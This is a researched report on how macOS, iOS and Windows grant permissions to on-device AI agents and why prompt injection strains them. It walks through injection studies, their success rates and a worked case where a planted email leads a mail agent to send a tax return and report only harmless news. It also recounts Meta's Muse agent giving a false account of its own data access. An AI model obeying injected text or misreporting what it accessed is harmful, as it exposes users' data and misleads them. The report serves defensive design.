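# Security and permission models for on-device AI agents on personal computers and phones

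## How operating systems grant permissions, and why AI agents strain them

An on-device AI agent is an AI system that acts on a person's own computer or phone. It opens files, runs commands, clicks through apps and sends messages, often in response to a single request in ordinary language. The operating system (macOS, Windows or Linux on a computer, iOS or Android on a phone) allows or blocks each action. These systems have long-standing rules about what users and apps may do, but few ways to express that an agent acts for a user with only part of that user's authority, or that it may pass a smaller part to a helper.

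"On-device" refers to where the agent's actions happen. The model, which takes in text or screenshots and picks the next step, may run on the same machine or on a company's server. If it runs on a server, whatever the agent reads leaves the machine as part of the model's input. The software around the model, which developers call the runtime, runs on the device, where it offers the model a set of tools and carries out the calls. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, points out that a model can run entirely on the PC and still have tools that read, change or execute things there. Running the model locally therefore helps with privacy but doesn't solve the permission problem.

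Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the main loop of such a runtime. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, and three similar agents. A message or a timer starts the loop. The runtime builds a prompt from the request, stored notes and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, such as one to read a file. The runtime executes the call, appends the output to the same text (the context) and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a step limit.

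### User accounts and app permissions

An operating system grants permissions to principals, which are identities it can also attribute actions to. On a desktop, the most important principal is the user account. On Linux or macOS, a running program normally carries the ID number of the account that started it. When the program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares that number with the file's owner and access rules. Windows similarly compares a token attached to the program with an access list attached to the file.

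In the basic form of this model, the comparison does not depend on which program requests access, so a photo editor can open the same letters as the word processor that produced them. A program can access most of what its user can, with some exceptions, such as system settings that need an administrator's password. This made sense for machines that many people shared, where the main worry was one user reading or overwriting another's files.

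Phones came later, and their designers assigned permissions by app. Each app is its own principal, with private storage that other apps cannot open, and it must ask the user before using the camera, contacts or location. Android builds this on the older mechanism by giving each app its own user ID. Desktop systems, most visibly macOS, have since adopted parts of this model.

Both arrangements work best when people can judge a program before they trust it. Apple has a permission that opens almost the whole disk, partly for backup software. Such software scans storage according to its backup rules, and a user who knows what it does knows roughly what the permission is for. But an agent with the same permission, as Shivam notes, can read the information, interpret it and act on what it finds.

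### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Authority is everything a principal can do, directly or through others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), uses "permission" for one specific allowed operation and "authority" for all the resources and effects within a principal's reach. Ambient authority is the part a program has merely because of the account it runs under. The program names a file and an operation, and the system looks up the account, so a request to open a tax return includes no evidence of who wanted it opened or why.

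*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how permissions can fail even when nobody has written faulty code. About eleven years before the paper, the timesharing company Tymshare had a compiler that any customer could run. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

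A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the authority the customer gave it by running it, with no way to mark which one it was using for a given write. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen boolean operators. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits stated operations on it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the customer would have had to supply a token for that file, which the customer would not have had.

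Programs that use a person's whole account also blur the record of who acted. An agent that runs under its user's account is impersonating the user, even if its makers call it something else. Delegation means giving another actor authority to act on one's behalf while the record still shows who acted and for whom. For example, an assistant who signs a letter "for" the manager is acting by delegation because the letter shows both people, whereas signing with only the manager's name is impersonation, even with the manager's full approval, because a later reader cannot tell who signed.

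### What an agent adds

Ordinary programs have had most of their users' authority for decades, and on most computers this has been tolerable. A developer fixes in code what an ordinary program will do with that authority, whereas an agent's next action depends on what it has just read. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an invoice, compare it with a spreadsheet and reply to it. The agent may search one folder or the whole disk, and may compare the files locally or upload both to a web service. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission for one way of reaching a goal need not cover another. Written procedures do not remove the uncertainty, since Pirch and colleagues observe that the same procedure can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the surrounding text.

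*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, by the independent researchers Sharma and Shah (2026), proposes a new control layer for agents. It traces the mismatch between agents and operating systems to the process, the operating system's unit for a running program. A process has an owner, memory and a share of processor time, but no field for the goal it serves or the person who delegated the work.

AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page, message or file as an instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such attacks particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. The loop described above makes the problem worse because it puts the user's request and a stranger's email in the same context. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four agents they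 examined. All four also enforced file access at the same privilege level as input processing, so a compromise of one could compromise the other. Developers often add a written warning against obeying instructions in documents, but the warning is also just text in the context, and later text can override it.

So an agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense, but it can be confused in many more ways. The Tymshare customer could supply only one file name, while the sender of an email can give an agent a whole plan, with reasons for following it. Capabilities alone would not solve this problem, because an agent that properly holds a token for sending mail can still use it to send the wrong thing.

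### How often injected instructions work

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the test closest to everyday use. They installed a real OpenClaw agent on a virtual machine and connected it to working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a folder of planted files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They then created 169 cases by hiding instructions in emails, chats, documents, web posts and code repositories. Each case had one of five aims, such as getting the agent to read the private inbox and forward a summary to an outsider. They counted an attack as successful if the planted text affected the agent's behaviour and the attacker's aim was achieved. A language model judged the records, and the researchers also inspected outgoing mail and transaction logs where an aim left such traces.

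Across five models, the attacks succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases. For email, the range was 2% to 20%, with fifty emails per model. The study has no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so small gaps between models mean little (2% is one successful email attack and 6% is three).

All fifteen group-chat attacks worked on all five models. Zhao and colleagues found the likely reason in OpenClaw's code, which passed messages from any group member to the model in the role meant for the user. A stranger in the group therefore had the same trust level as the owner, where trust level means how far a system lets an actor or piece of data influence sensitive actions. A better model might help, but the runtime had discarded the sender's identity before the model saw the message.

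Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports tests of agents that operate a graphical interface directly. An automated attacker refined its injections against 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 7.14% of attempts succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5. All the successes against Opus 5 were in one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it gave the attacker more tries and more knowledge than most real attackers have. However, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, reports that its strongest attackers still get through the most robust models tested.

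The improvement may be enough for some tasks, but it is a weak basis for a permission system. An agent that handles email reads thousands of messages that anyone can write, and a single successful attack may permanently expose one of the user's documents.

### Ana's laptop

As an example, Ana's laptop runs a general assistant, which takes her requests and passes them on; a mail agent, which reads her mail and answers some of it; and a coding agent, which works on a project in one folder. The coding agent has started another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task, which is to run the tests. All of them run under Ana's account, as programs do when a person installs and opens them in the usual way.

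Ana asks the assistant whether anything in her mail needs attention, and the assistant passes the question to the mail agent. One new message is from a stranger posing as her accountant's office. The stranger writes that last year's tax return is missing from the file, that Ana has already agreed to send it, and that it should go to the address below.

The runtime adds the message to the context, a few lines after Ana's own request. The model produces calls to search for the tax return and then open it. The runtime gives the file's name to the kernel, which opens the file because the program runs as Ana and Ana owns the file. The model then produces a call to reply with the file attached. The runtime sends the reply using the login for Ana's mailbox that it needs for its normal work, and the mail server accepts it. The assistant tells Ana that two clients would like an answer by Friday.

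Every check in this sequence worked as its designers intended. The kernel checked whether Ana was allowed to read the file, and the mail server checked whether she was allowed to send mail. Neither could check whether she wanted this file sent to this address. On a recent Mac, the agent's app might also have needed her permission to open her documents folder, but she would probably have granted it when she set up the agent. On a phone, the attack might have failed sooner because the mail agent could not have opened another app's private files, but that restriction would also have prevented the agent from doing some of the work she installed it for.

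Forbidding the mail agent to attach files would not solve the problem either, because Ana's real accountant may well ask for the same document next week. The mail agent can also write a note into the project folder, where the coding agent may mistake it for part of the task and pass it to a sub-agent that runs commands under Ana's account. A stranger who can influence the mail agent may therefore be able to use one or two other agents to reach nearly anything that Ana can.

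### What the builders need from the operating system

Better permissions could have limited what happened after the model mistook the stranger's text for an instruction, but they would not have prevented the mistake. A team building Ana's agents would want seven things from the operating system.

1. A distinct identity. The mail agent has to be a principal of its own, separate from Ana and from the coding agent. Nobody can write a rule for an actor that the system cannot tell apart from its user, so most of the other needs depend on this one.

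2. Narrow grants. The mail agent needs the mailbox and perhaps a folder of documents that Ana often sends out. It has no use for her source code or her saved passwords. Grants should be narrow in operations as well as in files: Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. (Enforcing that difference after the agent has read the document takes some way of labelling data and following it.) Sharma and Shah would add limits on time and on the parameters of each call.

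3. Attenuated delegation. Attenuation means reducing authority when an actor passes it on, so that the receiver never has more than the giver. The sub-agent that runs tests could do with the project folder and no network. By default, though, a program that another program starts runs under the same account with the same reach. A line in the sub-agent's prompt about staying in its folder does not change that.

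4. Parallel operation. Ana goes on typing while her agents work. An ordinary desktop gives her one pointer, one active window and one clipboard, and an agent that uses screen automation (operating an app by reading its screen and simulating taps, clicks and typing) competes with her for all of them. It may paste what she copied, or type into the letter she is writing. The agents need somewhere else to work, or a way to use apps that does not go through the screen.

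5. Meaningful consent. Ana should get one question, about sending her tax return to an address she has never used, at the moment when it matters. Forty questions about forty opened files would only teach her to click "Allow". Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that a system can be sparing with its questions: they put a rule-based check in front of each tool call, and it stopped every attack in their benchmark while interrupting 9 of 899 calls during ordinary tasks. They had written the rules with those attacks in mind and tested them with one model, so the result may not carry over to attacks that the rules did not anticipate. The question also has to appear somewhere the agent cannot click, or an agent that controls the screen could answer it for her.

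6. Revocation, which means withdrawing authority already granted, including authority since passed on. If Ana becomes suspicious and closes the mail agent, a reply may still be waiting in a queue and another agent may still be acting on the note in the project folder. Changing her password is a blunt tool that may lock her out along with them. She needs to be able to withdraw what the mail agent had, and whatever it handed on, without stopping everything else. The tax return is gone in any case.

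7. Attribution. Under one shared account the file log and the mail server both name Ana. A useful record would show that the mail agent opened the file on her behalf, after reading a message from a particular sender, and it would sit where the agent cannot edit it. The agent's own report is a poor substitute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants managed this sort of success 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, against 13 models of the 2025 generation. The organisers gave attackers unusually full information and treat their rates as an upper bound. Even so, a cheerful summary about two clients and a Friday deadline is no evidence that nothing else happened.

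## macOS and iOS: permissions granted to apps

On a Mac, the ownership check that Ana's mail agent passed is the first of several. *On File System Permissions*, a guide by Apple support engineer Quinn, lists five mechanisms that control access to files. The two oldest are owner-based permissions and access lists, which other desktop systems also have. The App Sandbox confines apps whose developers adopt it. Mandatory access control adds rules that apply even to programs running under the file owner's account, and Endpoint Security lets third-party security software block file operations.

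Users see app permissions mostly through Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which 9to5Mac describes as the subsystem that prompts them to allow, limit or deny an app's requests for sensitive data and for hardware such as the camera. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, apps have needed the user's consent since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, to open the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive, and external or network drives. Contacts, calendars and photos have their own prompts. TCC treats the app as a principal, much as a phone does, although the app still runs under the user's account.

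### What a grant covers

When the user clicks "Allow", macOS stores the decision in a database, together with the app's identifier and a description of its code signature. The signature is a cryptographic seal that the developer applies using a certificate from Apple, and it includes a Team ID that identifies the developer. When the app requests access again, macOS checks that the running program still matches the stored description. An update from the same developer keeps the permission, but a copy that someone else has altered does not. macOS 27 adds a similar check for servers by letting Mac apps use App Attest, which a developer's server can use to verify that a genuine copy of its app is connecting.

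A team building an agent therefore gets a fairly reliable record of whose software made a request, but the record doesn't include the task. If Ana gives the mail agent's app access to her Documents folder to attach an invoice, the same grant covers the stranger's request for her tax return, and it lasts until she turns it off. If one company ships her assistant and her mail agent inside a single app, TCC cannot distinguish between them.

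macOS tries to find a "responsible" app for each process, and it normally treats a command-line tool as part of the app that launched it. A coding agent that Ana runs in Terminal, Apple's command-line app, therefore uses Terminal's permissions, including any she granted years ago for an unrelated script. The sub-agent that runs the tests uses them too. A helper that the system's own service manager starts in the background may need a separate permission, so in *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, Elliott, an Apple engineer replying to the maker of a backup product, recommends testing access through the privileged helper and not through the main app. Neither way of launching a helper limits it to some of the parent app's permissions, so a developer who wants that limit has to build it separately.

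An agent that works across apps usually wants at least one of three broad permissions.

Full Disk Access gives an app access to nearly everything the user has stored, including mail, messages and browsing history. According to Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, the permission largely bypasses the usual protections so that backup apps can work. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to his app, Micro.blog, that tried to read the Messages database on his Mac. macOS blocked the attempt because the app did not have Full Disk Access.

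The Accessibility permission, which Apple meant for assistive technology, lets an app inspect other apps' windows and send them clicks and keystrokes. Screen automation needs this access, as do many older utilities that move windows or respond to keyboard shortcuts.

Automation lets one app send scripted commands to another. It is the narrowest of the three permissions because macOS requires the user's approval for each pair of apps, but the target app carries out the commands with its own permissions. Reece also tried to reach the same database this way, by having his app script Terminal, which can hold Full Disk Access. macOS prompted him to confirm that the app could control Terminal. A user who clicks "Allow" may be giving the app access to the whole disk, because Terminal then becomes a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

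### macOS 27 and other apps' data

Apple narrowed some of these routes in macOS 27 (Golden Gate). Mac apps can keep their data in containers, folders that the system reserves for one app or for a group of apps from one developer. Starting in macOS 15, the system prompted the user when an app tried to read another developer's container. macOS 27 denies such access by default without a prompt, and the user can change the decision only in the Privacy & Security settings, according to the release note quoted in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*.

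This default is useful for agents because a hijacked agent can no longer rely on a tired user clicking "Allow". However, the function that looks up a shared container returns a plausible location even when the app is not allowed to access it. The refusal comes later, when the app tries to read, and looks like a missing file. An agent that gets this error may tell its user that the data does not exist. The article advises developers to attempt one read early, explain any refusal in plain words and not retry.

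The new boundary follows the Team ID, so it does not separate two agents from the same company, even if one reads strangers' email and the other handles passwords. It also works poorly for agents that run as bare command-line programs. According to the same article, Apple's stopgap for a process without an app identifier is temporary Full Disk Access, so a tighter default can push a developer towards the broadest permission available.

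A file picker avoids much of this. On macOS, selecting a file in the system's own dialog grants the app access to that file. This is the nearest thing on the Mac to Hardy's capability. It suits Ana when she wants to hand over one spreadsheet, but helps little when she has asked an agent to find the spreadsheet for her.

Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes a researcher who found two other changes in macOS 27. Apple moved the user's consent database to a protected location, so attackers with Full Disk Access can no longer alter the privacy settings. macOS also now shields the data folders of a hand-picked set of apps outside the App Sandbox. Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, but it could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. A commenter on the post complained that some of Firefox's files are meant to be edited by hand. A fixed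 list of protected apps will tend to leave out some that need protection and hinder legitimate work on others.

### Muse, ChatGPT and the limits of an app's identity

In September 2026, a dispute over Muse, Meta's newly launched AI agent, showed how hard it is to establish afterwards what an agent was allowed to do. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* relates the account of Jason Aten, an Inc. columnist who had been testing Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for such tests. After he and a podcast co-host had been texting about the new iPhone, Muse suggested that he write an article about it. When he asked how it knew, Muse answered that the Mac app read incoming notifications and that it had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that Muse was syncing a local Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He said he had never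 given it Full Disk Access.

Meta denied that this could have happened without consent. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and an optional Messages connector, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. David Singleton, a Meta executive, added that even a bug in the app could not bypass these protections, and that what Muse had said about notifications was wrong.

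Reece's tests support Meta on the technical point, since Muse, like his own app, runs outside the App Sandbox and should have met the same block. The tests can't show which settings were on when Aten's messages synced. The most likely explanation seems to be that Aten forgot or misunderstood a permission he had granted, but this is a guess, and Reece himself thought it very hard to reconstruct what went wrong. Both sides could agree that the agent's account of its own access was worthless.

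Security researchers had long asked Apple to report TCC events to Endpoint Security so that their tools could trace a permission request to the app behind it. Apple began doing so in macOS 15.4, although 9to5Mac found the first version rough. A log of these events could show whether and when somebody granted Full Disk Access, but it would not show which messages the agent read afterwards or which request it read them for.

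An app's identity can also mislead when someone else controls the app. Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, which OpenAI has since fixed. Malware already on the computer could take over the app, read the full conversation history and make ChatGPT run commands, such as opening other apps, under OpenAI's name. Malware with few permissions could therefore use those of an app with many. Patrick Wardle, whose foundation found the flaw, compared an assistant to a building's doorman who holds the keys to every room. The sources behind the report knew of no victims.

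### Apple's warning and macOS 27.3

In October Apple publicly criticised how some developers used Full Disk Access. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* quotes its concern that these developers were exposing files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. Apple named no company, but said communication apps can also compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with, a harm that the user's own consent cannot excuse. Some people were already using a cruder remedy, running their agents on a separate computer, which Engadget says contributed to a shortage of Mac minis.

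The promised controls appeared in the second beta of macOS 27.3 in November. MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reports that Apple issued the third public beta on 1 December 2026, so the controls were still in testing then and details may still change. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* expected a release in December.

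In macOS 27, Apple renamed the Accessibility setting "Device Control and Data Access". *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple's description of this single switch, which allows an app to send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. macOS 27.3 splits the setting into Accessibility, for assistive technologies, and System & App Protection Override, for apps that control other apps or automate tasks. With the override, a user can choose the target apps, for example letting an agent operate Mail but not Messages.

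Users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* adds that an indicator now shows when one app controls another through the override. Ana can therefore see when an agent is working while she types, although the agent still has no desktop of its own.

Full Disk Access has a similar new option and a longer approval process, which Tsai (2026) describes in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. The default button is now "Choose Folders". To grant full access, a user has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm a red button for each type of data, turn the access on, enter a password and confirm once more. According to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, the warning tells the user that the Mac will not be able to protect their data from the app. Because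 of the password step, an agent that can click buttons on the screen still cannot grant full access unless it also knows the password.

The Mac can limit an app's access to particular folders and particular other apps, which is closer to the narrow grants that Ana's agents need. These limits don't control what an agent does with the access it has. If Ana chooses the folder of documents that her accountant usually asks for, the mail agent can open the tax return and send it to the stranger. Asking her each time wouldn't necessarily catch this, because the question is about one app's access to another, not the recipient of a particular message.

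Developers got less control than users did. In the post Tsai quotes, Apple tells developers to be ready for access to only a few folders or apps. But macOS has no API that lets an app specify which folders it needs or check which ones it can access. Elliott confirms that an app can't detect whether it has Full Disk Access either, and suggests trying to access a few important locations and warning the user if that fails. An agent's developer must therefore write instructions that direct users to System Settings, then test whether the agent has access. An agent also can't request access to a folder for one task and give it up afterwards.

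The largest gap is that Apple applies the new process only to new requests. An agent that already had Full Disk Access keeps it, and a person who approved an agent in September without quite understanding the setting will not see the new warning. They would have to review the settings themselves. Turning the permission off stops further reading but does not retrieve what the agent has already copied. In Aten's case, copied data had already appeared on his phone.

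### Whether people understand what they approve

Apple argues that people should be allowed to give an app extraordinary access if they want to, provided they know what they are giving. This position is reasonable because it respects choices that an outright ban would override, and the new plain-language warnings are better than a switch with no explanation. However, the approach depends on people reading and understanding the warnings.

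*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. However, a minority noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well.

Those figures come from an old design, in which Android listed every permission before installation and the user could only accept them all or give up the app. The screens in macOS 27.3 interrupt users far more forcefully, so they should be more attentive, but they may not understand the permissions any better. A person who has just installed an agent wants it to work, and can click six red buttons without understanding what an attacker might do with the access through prompt injection.

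Research on permission requests from agents is newer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) examines how people decide whether an agent may have their data. People's decisions depended on the context, but each person was fairly consistent within a given context, and a model trained on the answers predicted about 85% of them. A system could use such predictions to ask fewer questions, but they would be a poor way to decide about access to Ana's tax return, where one wrong guess is enough to cause harm. Predicting people's choices also does not show that they understood the question.

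Testers of the beta have complained mainly about friction. Several early testers on Reddit, cited by Help Net Security, said that the control indicator appears in the menu bar whenever an app uses system-level control and that they cannot dismiss it. One found it especially annoying for apps already approved, such as window managers. If the indicator is nearly always on for harmless reasons, it will not help Ana notice harmful activity. Company administrators had a related complaint during the beta of macOS 27 itself. In *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control*, dmccluskey (2026) could find no way to manage the new prompts centrally. The third beta of 27.3 made it easier to add an app by listing those that recently requested permission, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*. It also removed the flags that let testers switch off some of the new protections.

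The developer Wojciech Kulik has a more substantial objection, which the German site ifun.de reports in *macOS 27.3*. He counted nine clicks to approve a window manager or similar utility. He also argues that the warnings, which mention personal files, browsing history and banking sites, mix what the permission grants with how someone might abuse it. He points out that the permission itself doesn't open protected files or capture keystrokes in secure password fields. He would prefer finer permissions that match what each app does.

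Kulik is right about a window manager, because its developer has fixed in code what it will do with its access. Apple's wording seems more accurate for an agent. If Ana has logged in to her bank in a browser, an app that can operate that browser can reach the bank, even without permission to open any files. The warning describes the app's authority, while Kulik describes its permission. macOS shows the same text for both kinds of app, so the warning that informs users of agents also alarms users of window managers. Viticci (2026) took a milder view in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*.

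Agent developers are also adding their own permission settings. ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access* describes an unreleased option that would let Google's Gemini work with any file on a Mac, use the network and act through apps such as Mail without asking each time. Gemini would still ask before buying something, creating an account or accepting legal terms. These are better times to ask than when Gemini opens a folder, because the user is approving the action that matters. But the prompts would come from Google's software, so the protection would depend on how well that software recognises sensitive actions.

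### iOS: actions that apps declare

Apple restricted apps more tightly on the iPhone than on the Mac from the start. Podfeet's *Feedback & Followups* (2025) describes a two-stage permission process on the iPhone. A developer first needs an entitlement, a declaration attached to the app that Apple can review, and only then may the app ask the user for permission. Apple can reject a flashlight app that wants the user's contacts at the first stage. Over time, Apple has added finer choices, such as sharing a few photos instead of the whole library. Mac apps originally had no sandbox, and Apple has gradually added restrictions, often despite protests from people who relied on the earlier freedom.

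An iPhone app cannot open another app's private files or tap its buttons. Siri AI, Apple's assistant, instead acts through App Intents, Apple's framework for actions that an app declares in advance. The developer of an invoicing app might declare an action called "send invoice", with a customer and an amount as its inputs. Siri AI chooses the action and fills in the inputs, and the app's own code performs the action with the app's own data. The developer can require that the phone be unlocked or that the user confirm the action.

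This grants much narrower access than screen automation. The system can identify which operation the assistant is requesting, and the assistant can perform only the operations that the app's developer has provided. Useful actions are therefore unavailable until someone writes them. Coverage is growing. Multiplayer.it's *Disponibile la beta 3 di iOS 27.3* lists new Siri AI functions in Files, Mail, Messages, Photos and other apps, though Siri AI remains unavailable on iPhones in Europe. TecnoAndroid reports that developers will also be able to write instructions in Markdown, a simple text format, so that Siri can coordinate several steps across apps.

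App Intents still leave Siri AI open to the confused deputy problem. If Siri AI reads a stranger's message and then calls a properly declared action to send a file, the app that handles the action receives an ordinary system request. The Markdown instructions also raise a question of trust, because outside developers write them and Siri is supposed to follow them. Apple will have to prevent one app's instructions from influencing what Siri does in another.

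Outside developers can declare actions for Siri AI to call, but iOS gives their own assistants no general way to call the actions of other apps. Those assistants can open links, receive what the user shares with them, or start a shortcut that the user has built. Apple documents an entitlement that lets people in Japan set the iPhone's side button to launch another company's voice assistant, but this gives the assistant no authority over other apps.

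A mail agent on Ana's iPhone would therefore need its own login to her mailbox. iOS would keep it out of her other apps. But if she had once emailed the tax return to her real accountant, the agent could find it in her sent messages and forward it to the stranger without involving the phone's permission system.

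## Windows: separate accounts, sessions and containers for agents

macOS treats an agent as an app that works inside Ana's account. On Windows, Microsoft has been giving agents accounts of their own, much as if a colleague had started using the same PC. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) set out this design in October 2025, alongside Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that uses screen automation.

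### An account and a workspace for each agent

An agent account is a standard Windows account, so it has no administrator rights. Users can share files with it as they would with another person who uses the PC. Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to be signed by a trusted source, which makes it possible to block an agent that turns out to be malicious or badly behaved.

The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session (a logged-in environment with its own desktop, clipboard and input). Ana can keep typing in her session while the agent clicks through apps in its own, and she can watch it or take over. According to Microsoft's documentation for the preview, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, and its memory and processor use vary with activity. The documentation also lists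 a known issue in which Windows treated the agent as another person, so anyone who tried to shut down a PC during a Copilot Actions conversation could get a warning that someone else was still using it.

The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to every user of the machine. In the earliest preview, the same switch also gave agents read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders in the user's profile. The only way to limit this access was to turn the feature off. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (November 2025) called the workspace a potential security disaster and noted that Microsoft itself was warning about the risks.

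Later preview builds have a settings page for each agent, where the user can always allow access to the six folders, never allow it, or have Windows ask every time. This is a clear improvement, although the choice still covers all six folders together. Under Microsoft's own principles, in the same document, privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and the option to always allow access to all six folders meets none of these criteria.

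### One file request, step by step

Suppose Ana's mail agent runs under its own account and she has not yet shared any folders with it. The stranger's email has led the model to produce a call to open the tax return in her Documents folder.

When the agent's process asks to open the file for reading, Windows checks the process's access token against the file's access-control list. The token contains the security identifiers of the agent's account and its groups. Each entry on the list specifies an identifier and the operations that Windows should allow or refuse it. A file in Ana's profile normally has entries for Ana, administrators and the system itself. None of these matches an identifier in the agent's token, so Windows refuses the request, even though Ana owns the file and is sitting at the PC.

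If the agent then requests access to her folders, Windows prompts Ana. When she agrees, the agent's access appears in the folders' ordinary access settings, where Microsoft says she can see it. When the agent tries again, Windows finds a matching entry and returns a handle, a reference the process uses to read the file. If auditing is on for that file, the log records the access under the agent's account, not Ana's.

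Windows makes this check when a process opens a file and does not repeat it for every read. If Ana later removes the agent's access, the agent can't open the file again, but a handle it already holds keeps working until the process closes it or ends.

One advantage of this design is that almost nothing in the sequence is new. Windows has enforced access-control lists between human users for decades, and administrators already know how to inspect them. The agent also gets whatever any other account on the PC would get, including apps installed for all users and folders open to all of them, such as the public profile, so a file that Ana once put in the public folder for her family is open to her agents too.

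### Consent shared between connectors

Many agents reach apps and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model. Microsoft calls the programs that provide these tools agent connectors, and Windows keeps a registry of them. According to Microsoft's preview documentation for developers, Windows runs these connectors by default in a separate session under an agent account. A connector contained this way cannot reach the user's settings, credentials or open windows, but it can use the internet and run programs within its own session.

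When a connector asks for the user's files, Windows gives the permission to the host app, which is the app the user is talking to, and every connector used by that host gets the same access. If Ana's assistant uses one connector for spreadsheets and another for weather forecasts, letting the first into her documents also lets the second in. So a separate account may hold several programs from different developers, and Windows does not separate their access to the user's files.

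Another problem is that connectors that do less to identify themselves to Windows may end up with more access. Containment works only for connectors in Microsoft's signed package format or with an equivalent registration. Connectors in the simpler MCP bundle format can't run contained, and a user who wants them has to turn on "Reduce protections for agent connectors", a setting Microsoft intends for testing. A developer whose connector needs the user's own session has to ship it unpackaged.

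### Microsoft Execution Containers

The agent workspace suits an assistant that operates apps, but a coding agent that runs a hundred short commands an hour has little use for a second desktop. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, June 2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let a developer write one policy and choose how strongly to isolate the code. The policy is a JSON file that lists which folders the code may read or change, whether it may use the network, and whether it may access resources such as the clipboard. MXC translates the policy into rules that the chosen type of container can enforce.

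Microsoft published the source code, and *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) describes how the June version worked. It blocked access to the network and clipboard by default. Nothing in it was specific to AI, and Holmwood notes that it would confine a plugin or a script pasted from a website just as well.

**Process containers** are the lightest kind. On Windows they use AppContainer, an existing sandbox that gives a process its own identifier and almost no access. The policy then grants access to folders and, if the developer wants it, the internet. The process still belongs to Ana's account, but Windows opens a file only if the file's access list permits both Ana and the container. The operating system thus enforces attenuation, since the process can never reach more than Ana can and usually reaches far less. MXC creates the process suspended and attaches the limits on clipboard and simulated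 input before letting it run.

The process shares Ana's Windows kernel and runs within her session, but it starts quickly, which matters to a developer waiting for a test to finish. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent was an early product to use this approach. On PCs without the newest system functions, the standard build of MXC has to write temporary entries into the access lists of the user's own files. It records each entry so it can remove them later, even after a crash.

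**Session containers**, like the agent workspace, use a separate account. According to Holmwood, MXC has Windows create a new agent user, shares the requested folders with it, starts a session, runs the program, then stops the session and removes the user. Because the account is new, the program starts without Ana's profile, her registry settings or the secrets that Windows encrypts for her account. The agent can't use her browser logins, even for legitimate work, so somebody has to set up its apps and logins again. The machine also has to support a second session while the work lasts.

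Permission to use a folder extends to everything inside it, so a request for the root of the disk would have added the agent to the permissions of nearly every file. Microsoft's developers added a filter that silently drops requests for disk roots and system folders. In a code comment, they call it an emergency mitigation and list ways around it, such as links and old-style short file names. They wanted a proper fix in Windows itself. Holmwood could not tell what an agent user could do beyond the shared folders, because the Windows component that sets its privileges had not been released.

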